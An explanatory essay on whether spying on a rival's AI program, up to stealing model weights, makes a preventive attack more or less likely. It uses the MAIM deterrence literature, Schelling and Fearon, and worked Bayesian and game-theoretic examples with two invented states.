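# Whether spying on a rival's AI program makes a preventive attack less likely

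## What intelligence access means, and three effects it can have

A state that can spy on a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) program learns what the program can do and how its owners intend to use it. The spying can go as far as holding a copy of the rival's best model. If the state loses that access, the argument goes, its leaders will be more afraid, plan for the worst and feel pressure to attack the program while they still can.

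In practice, the argument is mostly about the United States and China, and it is in tension with the usual advice on AI security. In his essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for data centers that have no connection to outside networks and are guarded like a secure military base. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants government audits and vetted staff for the most dangerous models. Both writers treat successful foreign spying as only a loss. If the argument is right, some of the information a spy obtains makes his government less likely to attack, and decisions about security should account for the downside of blocking it.

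### What the weights are

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. Training, a long computation on thousands of specialized chips, adjusts these numbers little by little until the model does better at its tasks. The finished numbers are the model weights, which RAND, an American research organization, defined in a 2024 report as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". The same report uses "frontier model" for one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time, so an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model when more advanced ones appear.

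Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model. Most of what spies have stolen in the past was less immediately usable. Engineers with stolen plans for a bomber, for example, still had to build it. Aschenbrenner compares the theft of weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. That slightly overstates the case, because the thief needs a data center to make much use of the weights. In an essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States partly through theft, with computing power as their main limit.

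The same file also provides knowledge, because analysts can run the model and test it on any task. A single theft therefore gives the thief both information about the rival's strength and a share of that strength. Most of the confusion about the argument comes from this double effect.

A copy of a model's weights does not include the methods used to train it, which Aschenbrenner calls "algorithmic secrets". A thief with only the weights has that model but may have little idea how to train the next one. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would not help China much without the training methods. He guessed that the methods developed over the following years could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. These are one man's estimates, and they rely on his forecast of very fast progress.

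### Forms of access, from the least revealing to the most

Intelligence access means a state's ability to learn about a rival's AI program without the rival's consent. It doesn't include test results that a company publishes or model weights that it posts for anyone to download.

Satellite images reveal the least. Large data centers are hard to hide, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats them as visible from orbit. An analyst can watch the construction, cooling plant and power supply, and estimate roughly how many chips the site could hold. National technical means is the Cold War term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, used to monitor another state. According to *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century* (Fink, 2019), Washington and Moscow made it easier to monitor each other this way after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, around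 the time they set up their hotline. The method suited missiles because analysts could count them. It suits AI less well because, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in her own essay, the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. A photograph of a data center may not even show whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions.

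A state that intercepts staff messages learns what a rival laboratory's researchers believe about their test scores, delays and the next model's expected abilities. It can also be misled by their mistakes and exaggerations. Someone seeking a bigger budget may describe a middling result as a breakthrough, and a state that only reads the messages can't question the writer to find out.

The spying state can ask a human source, such as a recruited employee or contractor, why a training run stopped in March or whether the director believes the schedule. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the American laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, although he thought only some dozens needed the key details of any one breakthrough. Arnold mentions the indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google.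 However, a source may exaggerate to please his handlers or may be working for the other side.

A copy of the weights reveals the most about what a model can do, because analysts no longer depend on anyone's description of it. But the weights don't show what a government has decided to use the model for, and a well-placed human source may be more useful for learning that.

It is uncertain how much of this access states already have. Arnold cites an April 2025 report in which the consulting firm Gladstone AI judged that China probably already has access to important intellectual property at American laboratories, including model weights, through human sources and interception. But Arnold names no confirmed case of a foreign government holding frontier weights. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said his assumption was that China was downloading all American AI research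 every night.

### Preemption, preventive attack and crisis stability

Preemption is attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because Israeli leaders feared that Iraq, which had no nuclear weapon, might build one. International lawyers generally accept true preemption as self-defense and mostly reject preventive attack, so calling an attack preemptive helps to justify it.

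An attack on an AI laboratory is preventive if it is made because the lab's future models might give their owner crushing power. In another essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller calls this the path to conflict most relevant to the AI race. His definition includes cyberattacks and sabotage as well as missile strikes, and he distinguishes these from espionage meant to catch up with a rival.

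Much AI writing nevertheless uses "preemption" to mean preventive attack. Hendrycks and colleagues use both words. So does a critique of their proposals, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which uses "preemptive attack" for an attack on a state that is merely racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Others are stricter. Burdette and Demelash, for example, use the right term in their title, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The loose usage is older than the AI debate. The Bush administration, in its 2002 National Security Strategy, called strikes "preemptive" even where the threat was not yet imminent.

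The difference between preemption and prevention changes what a spy has to find out. Leaders considering preemption need to know whether an attack is about to happen, while those considering a preventive attack need a forecast of what the rival will have and want some years from now. A copy of the rival's current model is evidence, perhaps good evidence, for that forecast, but it can't settle the matter.

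Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, and each knows it. Putting several warheads on one missile can weaken this stability, because an attacker may destroy them all with only one or two of his own. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2010 favored fewer warheads per missile to reduce the incentive to strike first.

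Intelligence affects whether the condition "and each knows it" holds. Robert Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989; online 2014) explains that if striking first brings some advantage and war seems likely enough, a first strike may seem the least bad option even to a state that expects terrible retaliation. Because the decision depends on how likely war seems, two governments that would both prefer not to attack can each decide to do so if each misjudges what the other is about to do.

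Worst-case planning makes such misjudgments more dangerous. It means acting on the most dangerous estimate one can't rule out instead of the most likely one. Suppose a government's analysts think a rival's AI program is probably a year behind their own, with one chance in ten that it is a year ahead. A worst-case planner prepares for the rival to be a year ahead. Kreps draws on Robert Jervis, a theorist of international politics, to argue that states assume the worst when they can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and that striking sooner can then look rational. Her remedy is moderate openness, with published test results and visible signs of how much computing power each side uses. She doesn't propose letting rivals steal the models, so the claim that espionage also has a calming effect needs a separate argument.

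### Three effects of one theft

An invented case illustrates three separate effects that access can have. Norland and Estia are rivals, and Estia leads in AI. Norland's leaders fear that Estia's newest model could break into the computers that run their air defenses. Norland's intelligence service gets a copy of the model's weights, and its engineers test the model for a month and find that it can't break into those computers. The engineers also now have a better model than any of their own, and they use it to write software. During the operation, the service also learns which data center Estia uses to train its models.

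The first result, the change in what Norland's leaders believe, is the information effect. In this case it lowers their fear. If the model had gotten through the air defenses on the first afternoon, the information effect would have been just as large but would have raised their fear.

When a rival can use what it stole, the gap in power narrows. This is the equalizing effect, and Norland's new ability to use the model would produce it even if the tests had taught Norland nothing. Writers disagree about whether it is good for peace. Aschenbrenner worries most about China stealing a model that can do AI research by itself. He thinks the American lead would then vanish and both countries would race on with no time left for safety. Mueller describes a calmer scenario, in which Chinese leaders might be content to follow close behind the Americans and use their research. Espionage would then be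 a priority, and attacking American laboratories would look counterproductive because China would be relying on their work. The equalizing effect can also make one side less likely to attack and the other more likely, since Norland has less reason to attack once it has caught up, while Estia has lost its lead and may start to consider an attack of its own.

Knowing the data center's location is part of the targeting effect, the help that access gives a state planning an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues consider espionage stabilizing, but observe that a state learns from it "what to target". The nuclear powers faced the same tension. A talk at a 2017 meeting of the American Physical Society (APS) describes how arms control agreements gave each superpower information about where the other based its forces, which made it more confident that the other was keeping its word. The speaker also notes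 that better accuracy improves the chances of a successful first strike, other things equal. The coordinates of a missile base help both inspectors and bomber crews. When Estia's security staff find an intruder in their network, they may also be unable to tell whether he came to spy or to sabotage. Arnold, who writes from the defender's side, mentions theft and sabotage together throughout.

The mix of the three effects depends on the type of intelligence. Satellite images reveal locations and some information about scale, but they have no equalizing effect because they don't provide a model that can be run. The weights inform and equalize, but they don't reveal the location. Norland learned that from the operation, which it might have carried out without copying the model. A recruited researcher could produce all three effects.

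The argument under study rests on the information effect alone. If Norland holds back only because it now owns a model as good as Estia's, the cause is parity, which Norland could also have reached by building a better model itself. To isolate the information effect, suppose Norland's engineers test the model for a month and then lose the file, without learning anything about where Estia trains its models. If the argument is right, Norland will be less likely to attack at the end of that month than it was at the beginning. The argument doesn't explain restraint that lasts only while Norland has the file, and whatever the spies learn about locations counts against it.

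## The argument step by step, and who makes it

To conclude that spying makes Norland less likely to attack, one has to accept seven premises:

1. Without access, Norland's leaders don't know how capable Estia's AI program is or what Estia means to do with it.
2. When they don't know, they plan for the worst.
3. If the worst is true, attacking the program looks better to them than waiting.
4. Access reduces their uncertainty.
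5. What they learn is less alarming than what they feared.
6. They use what they learn more for reassurance than for planning an attack.
7. They couldn't have learned it in a way that costs Estia less.

The first six steps support the claim that access makes an attack less likely. The last matters only for advising Estia to tolerate the spying. If inviting inspectors would calm Norland just as well, spies might still help keep the peace, but Estia would have no reason to let them take its best model.

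### What depends on each premise

If Norland already has a good idea of what Estia is doing, Estia changes little by shutting out Norland's spies. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would be very hard to hide, partly because a rival can monitor its supply chains and researchers as well as its buildings. But Norland could know how big Estia's project is without knowing how good its models are.

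Worst-case planning can turn a small doubt into a reason to attack. Suppose Norland's leaders see one chance in ten that Estia is about to gain crushing power. They rate the harm of Estian domination at 100 and the harm of an attack, which they are sure would work, at 20. If they weigh the harm of domination by its probability, they expect to lose 10 by waiting and 20 by attacking, so they wait. If they plan for the worst, they treat the danger as certain, compare 100 with 20, and attack. If the stakes are high enough, leaders have a reason to attack even without worst-case planning. Leaders who rate domination at 500 and weigh it by its probability expect to lose 50 by waiting and 20 by attacking, so they attack.

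The argument assumes that an attack is a real option. If an attack would fail or bring nuclear retaliation, leaders may do nothing even if they are frightened, leaving no attack for access to prevent. Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker about as much as letting the United States finish its project. But they think a rival might still gamble on a limited attack with hacking, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons.

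Access may also leave Norland unsure how advanced Estia's AI is. Norland's engineers can test a stolen model thoroughly and still not know whether Estia has a better one on a separate network, and their findings go out of date. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to a critic, David Abecassis, who argues that once AI systems do all the AI research themselves, they could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. At that speed, a month-old intelligence report would be nearly worthless. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months to years.

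Whether the findings reassure Norland depends on what its leaders expected beforehand. Leaders who plan for the worst already assume the model is very dangerous, so almost anything the engineers find will be less alarming than they assumed. Leaders who go by their best guess are about as likely to learn that the model is more dangerous than they expected as to learn that it is less so. The claim that access brings good news is therefore most plausible for governments that plan for the worst, but even they could attack sooner if a test confirmed their fear.

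Good news doesn't rule out a later attack either, because of the targeting effect. The same spying that reassures Norland this year can give it the data center's address, which it can use in an attack next year.

Estia might be able to inform Norland without giving up a copy of its best model. It could let Norland's engineers send the model questions over a network connection. Norland would then have to trust that this really was Estia's best model and that Estia hadn't weakened it for the test. Stealing a copy would mostly remove the worry about weakening, because Estia wouldn't know that anyone was going to test the model, but Norland still couldn't be sure it had Estia's best one.

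### Espionage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea that spying can calm governments is older than the worry about AI. Michael Herman, a British intelligence officer who became a scholar, named two effects of spying in the title of his 2011 article, "Intelligence as Threats and Reassurance". An intrusion can frighten the state that discovers it, but what the spies learn can reassure their own government. In a 2003 law article, Christopher Baker argued that international law tolerates espionage because it helps states cooperate. A government can sign an agreement with a rival it distrusts if its spies can check whether the rival is complying.

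This older version rests on the information effect. Learning that a rival has forty missiles doesn't give a state more missiles. Writers on AI usually consider other effects too, because a stolen model is useful in itself and some of these writers want states to be able to sabotage each other.

Hendrycks and colleagues include espionage in what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance has to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals have a motive whether or not the state could control a superintelligence, because a controlled one would leave them at its owner's mercy and an uncontrolled one would threaten everybody.

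Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large projects are easy to damage. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground could take three to five times as long.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. At the bottom, a state spies on a developer's internal messages, employees' devices and buildings. The next step is covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants come next, followed by physical attacks on them and then wider hostilities. The ladder places the theft of model weights under covert sabotage, so the kind of access that reveals most about a model's abilities counts as a hostile act rather than ordinary spying.

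Espionage nevertheless comes first in their list of things that can make MAIM more stable, ahead of verification, sabotage and joint off-switches. This is partly because of the information effect, since a government that can tell a bid for dominance from a data center serving ordinary customers is less likely to attack the wrong target.

The other part is the targeting effect, which counts against the argument under study but helps to keep the peace under MAIM. A threat of sabotage is hard to believe if the state making it doesn't know what to sabotage. Good intelligence makes the threat credible, and the rival may then decide not to make its bid. Norland would then be calm because it could stop Estia if it had to, rather than because it had learned that Estia wasn't making a bid.

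Hendrycks and colleagues don't want states to rely on spies alone. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that AI systems might do the inspecting, by examining code and commands on site and reporting only whether the facility is making a destabilizing new model. If this worked, the inspected state would lose less than it would to theft, because its rival could be reassured without getting the model.

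Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, defended MAIM in September 2025 against critics who worried about attacks based on poor intelligence and rivals' limited view of each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these are dangers but say the race to superintelligence creates them with or without MAIM. They write that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would plausibly push states toward "early or miscalculated escalation", which is close to the first three premises. They also warn that "an opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic.

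The same security measures can keep rivals from seeing into a program and make it harder for them to disrupt, so it is hard to say which effect would cause the panic. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat hardening as a signal. They say that if a state ignores demands for transparency and negotiation and fortifies its project anyway, other states will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. In this case, rivals infer hostility from the new security measures themselves, and they might do so even if their spies had never learned much.

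Hendrycks and Khoja also predict that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. Suppose Russia could see an American project perfectly but couldn't copy or damage anything. It would have lost both hopes, and might learn only how far behind it was. In this example, Russia's restraint depends on the prospect of catching up or of sabotage. If the prediction is right, it supports the equalizing effect but is little evidence about the information effect. Hendrycks and Khoja base it on reasoning about incentives and cite no historical case.

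### Theft as an alternative to war

Katzke and Futerman come closest to making the full argument in print, with a dilemma for the United States. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, most clearly by undermining other states' nuclear deterrents, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If America's rivals can spy on its project, they may keep pace by stealing the results, in which case the United States would fund their progress as well as its own. If they can't spy on it, they may launch a preventive attack.

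The reasoning behind the second half is that a state unable to keep up in an arms race may try to disrupt the other side's program instead. Theft and attack are two ways to avoid losing, so a state that can't steal has more reason to attack. China could face this choice even if it knew exactly how good the American models were, so the dilemma depends mostly on the equalizing effect.

Katzke and Futerman's reasoning about secrecy suggests that spying could make a preventive attack more likely. They describe three situations where the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its rivals haven't grasped what superintelligence would mean, it misleads them about its progress, or China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race. Katzke and Futerman doubt that deception would work. But if it did, Chinese leaders who believed the Americans were years from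 success would have no urgent reason to strike, and a spy who discovered the truth would give them one.

Elsewhere in the paper, Katzke and Futerman treat information as calming when they discuss a treaty against building superintelligence. They compare the decision to race to a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

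Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine, so a state needs only a little confidence that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue on similar grounds that monitoring could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. They would combine satellites with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips, none of which requires handing over the weights.

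The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If a state that held back alone got −100 instead of 0, it would need to be about 93 percent sure that its rival would hold back too. When a mistake could mean subjugation, leaders may well want better evidence than a satellite can give. So the claim that only deep access would reassure them could be right, but this doesn't show that spying would make them 93 percent sure.

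People also mix the information and equalizing effects together when they informally debate whether protecting model weights speeds up the AI race. One argument, which relies on the equalizing effect, is that theft makes winning less valuable and losing less frightening, because the loser can soon copy the winning model. Better security would then raise the stakes for both sides and give each more reason to hurry.

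The other argument is about information. Two programs could be level while each government thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is far ahead. Each would spend more to be safe, see the other doing the same, and take this as a sign that it was right to worry. If each could test a copy of the other's best model, both would find that they were level and might slow down.

Neither argument is about attacks, and slowing a race doesn't necessarily prevent a war. A government that thinks it can still win may spend its money on research and leave its rival alone. One that no longer expects to catch up, like Russia in Hendrycks and Khoja's example, has less to gain from research and may be more tempted to attack.

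### The case for a secure lead

Aschenbrenner fears that theft would wipe out the American lead, which he thinks is needed for safety work. In Situational Awareness, he writes that a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He adds that Russia, Iran and North Korea also have capable hackers. This is a problem for anyone who wants to leave labs partly open to spying for the sake of peace, since a weakness that lets in the rival they want to reassure may let in the others too.

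Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives a similar reason for better security, which is that keeping spies out probably reduces racing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) The paper argues that a country further ahead has less need to rush, and that the United States can count on more of its lead if China can't steal the weights.

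A secure lead could also give the two governments time to negotiate. Suppose Estia needs eight months at full speed to build a superintelligent model, and Norland, working without a copy of Estia's current model, needs at least eighteen. Estia can spend almost ten months on safety tests and talks and still finish first. But suppose Norland steals the current model and could finish in six months. Any pause would then put Estia further behind, and the two governments may not have time to work out how to check each other's promises.

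Estia's ten-month lead is useful only if Estia knows about it. If Norland's labs are sealed as well, cautious Estian leaders may assume that the two programs are level and race anyway. So the side that is ahead also needs intelligence about its rival, even if it wants to keep the rival's spies out.

Norland also has to prefer talks to an attack. During the months when Estia feels safe, Norland's leaders can see themselves losing, and they may doubt that Estia will keep its promises once it has won. Estia's precautions might even make a strike more attractive. Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme security would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

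In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought tentatively identifies a related danger in merging the Western AI projects into one. China might respond by speeding up its own program, trying harder and earlier to steal the weights, or slowing the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. China could react this way even if it were well informed, because the merger itself would be evidence that the United States was making a serious bid to develop advanced AI first.

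The timing of a security crackdown may matter as much as its strength. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to demand one eventually, "if only on the cusp of superintelligence". He wants labs to start much earlier because a sudden effort would slow research more. A late crackdown could also be more dangerous. Norland might already have stolen a model good enough to speed up its own research, and would then lose sight of Estia's program when it had the most reason to fear it. If Estia had secured its labs years earlier, Norland would not have the stolen model, and it would not have to work out why its access had suddenly ended.

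## When better information prevents an attack and when it causes one

If Norland can no longer observe Estia's program, its leaders have to guess what Estia can do and whether Estia expects an attack, because Estian leaders who expect one may strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how such guesses reinforce each other, and the political scientist James Fearon explained why governments can't eliminate the guessing just by talking.

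### Fear of the other side's fear

In one of Schelling's examples, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, and so may shoot first. The man knows this, which gives him a reason to shoot, and the burglar knows that too.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small danger of attack could grow into a large one between rational people through a "multiplier" effect. His answer was no in the simplest case. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980), each side gets 1 point for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has some chance, *P*, of attacking through madness or error, and both sides know *P*.

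If *P* is the chance that its rival attacks, a side that waits gets (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P* on average, and a side that attacks gets 0.5(1 − *P*). (This leaves out its own chance of attacking by mistake, which doesn't change the comparison.) Waiting is better as long as *P* is below one half. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, each can see that the other has good reason to wait, so fear of the other side's fear adds no risk. If the chance is 80 percent for one side, the other attacks in self-defense, and the first side, expecting this, attacks too, which makes war certain.

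Fear of a surprise attack can build up gradually when each side relies on imperfect warning. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber, and with the same radar he can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will tell him to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. This puts its rival in more danger, and the rival usually has reason to do the same. Depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other, their fear either levels off or keeps growing.

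Schelling concluded that a state can gain by paying for its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. He also thought that a state with no plans for a surprise attack should want its enemy to see this for itself.

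Schelling's reasoning is close to the argument about AI espionage, but he was writing about attacks that might arrive within hours, so it applies more directly to preemption than to preventive attack. In his argument, better information helps only a state that is not planning an attack. He also cautioned that some improvements in warning could give both sides more false alarms.

### Why governments can't just tell each other

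War costs both sides something, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they don't find it. In his example, two states can divide $100 or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each state $20, and each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. But if each is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

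When two states each expect to win a war, they can't both be right, and they would find this out if they pooled what they knew. Fearon argues that they don't because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A weak state can get a better deal by pretending to be strong, while a strong one may have to hide its strength so that its enemy can't prepare for it. In July 1914, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning did little to change what German leaders believed.

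The 1904 war between Russia and Japan better illustrates the argument about spying. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved, but they couldn't correct the Russian mistake by announcing it, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining how Japan planned to win would also have helped Russia counter the plan.

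If a Russian spy had obtained a copy of the Japanese war plan, it might have convinced the tsar of Japan's strength, which Japan's diplomats couldn't do. Governments have more reason to believe a stolen document than a boast, as long as they don't suspect that somebody planted it. The tsar might then have offered Japan a deal that prevented the war. But it was Japan that had good spies, and what they learned about Russian weaknesses helped start the war by helping the Japanese army plan its offensive.

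Research on later disputes is also mixed. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) cites a study by Schultz of 1,654 military disputes between 1816 and 1980, which found that democracies' intentions were easier to read, that democracies bluffed less and that their rivals were less likely to resist their threats. It also cites Moon and Souva, who studied 211 territorial disputes and argued that reducing uncertainty about a rival's resolve may not reduce the risk of escalation when neither side can trust the other's promises. Fearon traces preventive war to this commitment problem and says such a war can occur even between states that agree completely about their relative power. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's causes to a race for superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment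 problem.

### What a spy's report does to the decision

Suppose Norland has to decide whether to attack Estia's AI program and can no longer bargain. An attack is sure to work. Let *p* be the chance that the program is dangerous, *L* Norland's loss if it leaves a dangerous program alone, and *C* its loss if it attacks. Norland attacks if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. With *L* = 100 and *C* = 25, it attacks whenever *p* is above 0.25.

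Norland's leaders first put *p* at 0.30. With no further information, they expect to lose 30 by waiting and 25 by attacking, so they always attack. If they could find out for certain whether the program was dangerous, they would attack only when it was, which is 30 percent of the time.

Now suppose that *p* is 0.20. Without information, they expect to lose 20 by waiting, so they never attack. With perfect information, they attack 20 percent of the time, so the same information that prevented most attacks when *p* was 0.30 now causes all of them.

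Real sources make mistakes, so this example gives Norland an informant in Estia's laboratory who is right 80 percent of the time, whether the program is dangerous or harmless. In 100 cases with *p* at 0.30, 30 programs are dangerous, and the informant correctly raises the alarm about 24 of them. He also wrongly raises it about 14 of the 70 harmless programs, for a total of 38 alarms. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a program is dangerous after an alarm is 24 out of 38, or 63 percent, so Norland attacks. After a reassuring report, the chance is 6 out of 62, or about 10 percent, so Norland waits. Norland attacks 38 times, and 14 of the attacks hit harmless programs.

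If the initial chance of danger is 0.20, then out of 100 programs 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless. The informant raises the alarm about 16 of each, so a program has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous after an alarm, and Norland attacks. After a reassuring report the chance is 4 out of 68, or about 6 percent, and Norland does not attack. Norland therefore attacks 32 times, and 16 of those attacks are on harmless programs.

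| Norland's estimate (*p*) | Information | Attacks in 100 cases | Attacks on harmless programs | Dangerous programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | None | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.30 | Right 60% of the time | 46 | 28 | 12 |
| 0.30 | Right 80% of the time | 38 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.30 | Perfect | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.20 | Right 60% of the time | 44 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.20 | Right 80% of the time | 32 | 16 | 4 |
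| 0.20 | Perfect | 20 | 0 | 0 |

If Norland reads the reports correctly, they don't reassure it on average, because those that raise its estimate of the danger balance those that lower it. In the case with 38 alarms, 24 dangerous programs trigger alarms and 6 get reassuring reports, which adds up to the 30 that Norland expected before it received any reports. Access prevents an attack only where Norland would have attacked without the information.

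At 0.20, an informant who is right 60 percent of the time leads to 44 attacks on Estia, more than a better informant would, because he raises more false alarms and each is just convincing enough for Norland to act on. If he were right less than about 57 percent of the time, his alarms would not push Norland over the threshold and there would be no attacks.

Norland gains from spying in every one of these cases. At 0.20, the informant who is right 80 percent of the time cuts Norland's average loss from 20 to 12, even though he leads Norland into 16 mistaken attacks. So Estia can't tell from Norland's wish to keep its access whether that access makes Estia safer.

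When the stakes are higher, Norland needs a more accurate informant before it will hold back. With *L* at 500, it attacks whenever the chance of danger is above 5 percent. If *p* = 0.20, a reassuring report from the informant who is right 80 percent of the time lowers that chance only to about 6 percent, so Norland still attacks. The same report from an informant who is right 90 percent of the time lowers it to below 3 percent, and Norland waits.

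Leaders may also trust their intelligence too much. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that certainty promotes peace when the available information justifies it, but that leaders and their advisers often think their information is more precise than it is. Suppose Norland would lose 60 by attacking and, as before, 100 from a dangerous program, and *p* is 0.20. After an alarm from the 80 percent informant, the chance of danger is 50 percent, so the expected loss from not attacking is 50 and an attack isn't justified. Leaders who treat the informant as infallible will attack after every alarm, or in 32 cases out of 100, though they would never have attacked without him.

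Accurate knowledge can also lead to war. In the *Hedging for Better Bets* model, a declining state starts a preventive war only when it knows the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own.

### Planning for the worst

Planning for the worst case can push a government over the threshold for attacking. Suppose Norland's analysts put the chance of danger at 0.20 on average but can't rule out 0.40, and its leaders act on the higher figure. They then expect to lose 40 by waiting, so without information they attack every time. If the analysts' average is right, with perfect information they would attack only 20 times in 100.

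The 80 percent informant helps almost as much. Even if the leaders start from an estimate of 40 percent, a reassuring report lowers it to 14 percent and they hold back, so they attack only after an alarm, which happens 32 times in 100. The same informant, reporting on the same programs, raises the number of attacks from 0 to 32 if Norland's leaders act on their analysts' average and lowers it from 100 to 32 if they plan for the worst.

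This is the strongest part of the argument, because fear of a rival's secret program might make leaders act on the higher figure. But leaders who assume the worst about Estia may also assume the worst about their informant. If they think he is right only 60 percent of the time, they still see a 31 percent chance of danger after a reassuring report, and they attack. His report prevents the attack only if they believe he is right more than two-thirds of the time.

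### When the watched state reacts

So far we have assumed that what Norland can see doesn't affect whether Estia's program is dangerous. But Estia's leaders might decide against a dangerous program if they expect Norland to find it.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) model this possibility in *Known Unknowns*. A state can make a military investment that would quickly shift the balance of power in its favor, and its rival can attack to prevent the shift. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the state expects that investing would provoke an attack, so it doesn't invest and there is peace. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete it in secret before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state has invested. Debs and Monteiro use the model to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

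The model concerns shifts in power that a state chooses to bring about. Monteiro writes in his website summary of *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts and that most of them come from military investments.

A small game with invented numbers shows how being watched can change Estia's behavior. A dangerous program is worth 10 to Estia if Norland doesn't attack. If Norland does attack, Estia loses 30 if it has such a program and 20 if it doesn't. Norland's losses are the same as in the first example, so it wants to attack only if the chance that Estia's program is dangerous is above 25 percent.

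Without spies, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. Estia would build the dangerous program if Norland never attacked, but not if Norland always did. In the stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. Estia builds a quarter of the time, which leaves Norland indifferent between attacking and waiting. Norland attacks half the time, which leaves Estia indifferent between building and holding back.

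If Norland has the informant who is right 80 percent of the time, and Estia knows about him (though not who he is), Estia builds only one time in 13. Out of 1,300 cases, 100 programs are dangerous and 1,200 are harmless. The informant raises an alarm for 80 of the dangerous ones and 240 of the harmless ones, so a quarter of his alarms are correct. After an alarm, Norland is again indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and attacking after about 36 percent of alarms is enough to keep Estia from building more often. Overall, Norland attacks about 9 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

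When Estia can react, even an informant who is right 60 percent of the time lowers the attack rate to about 27 percent. With a perfect source, Estia never builds and Norland never attacks. When Estia can't react and *p* is 0.20, the same 60 percent informant raises the attack rate from 0 to 44 percent.

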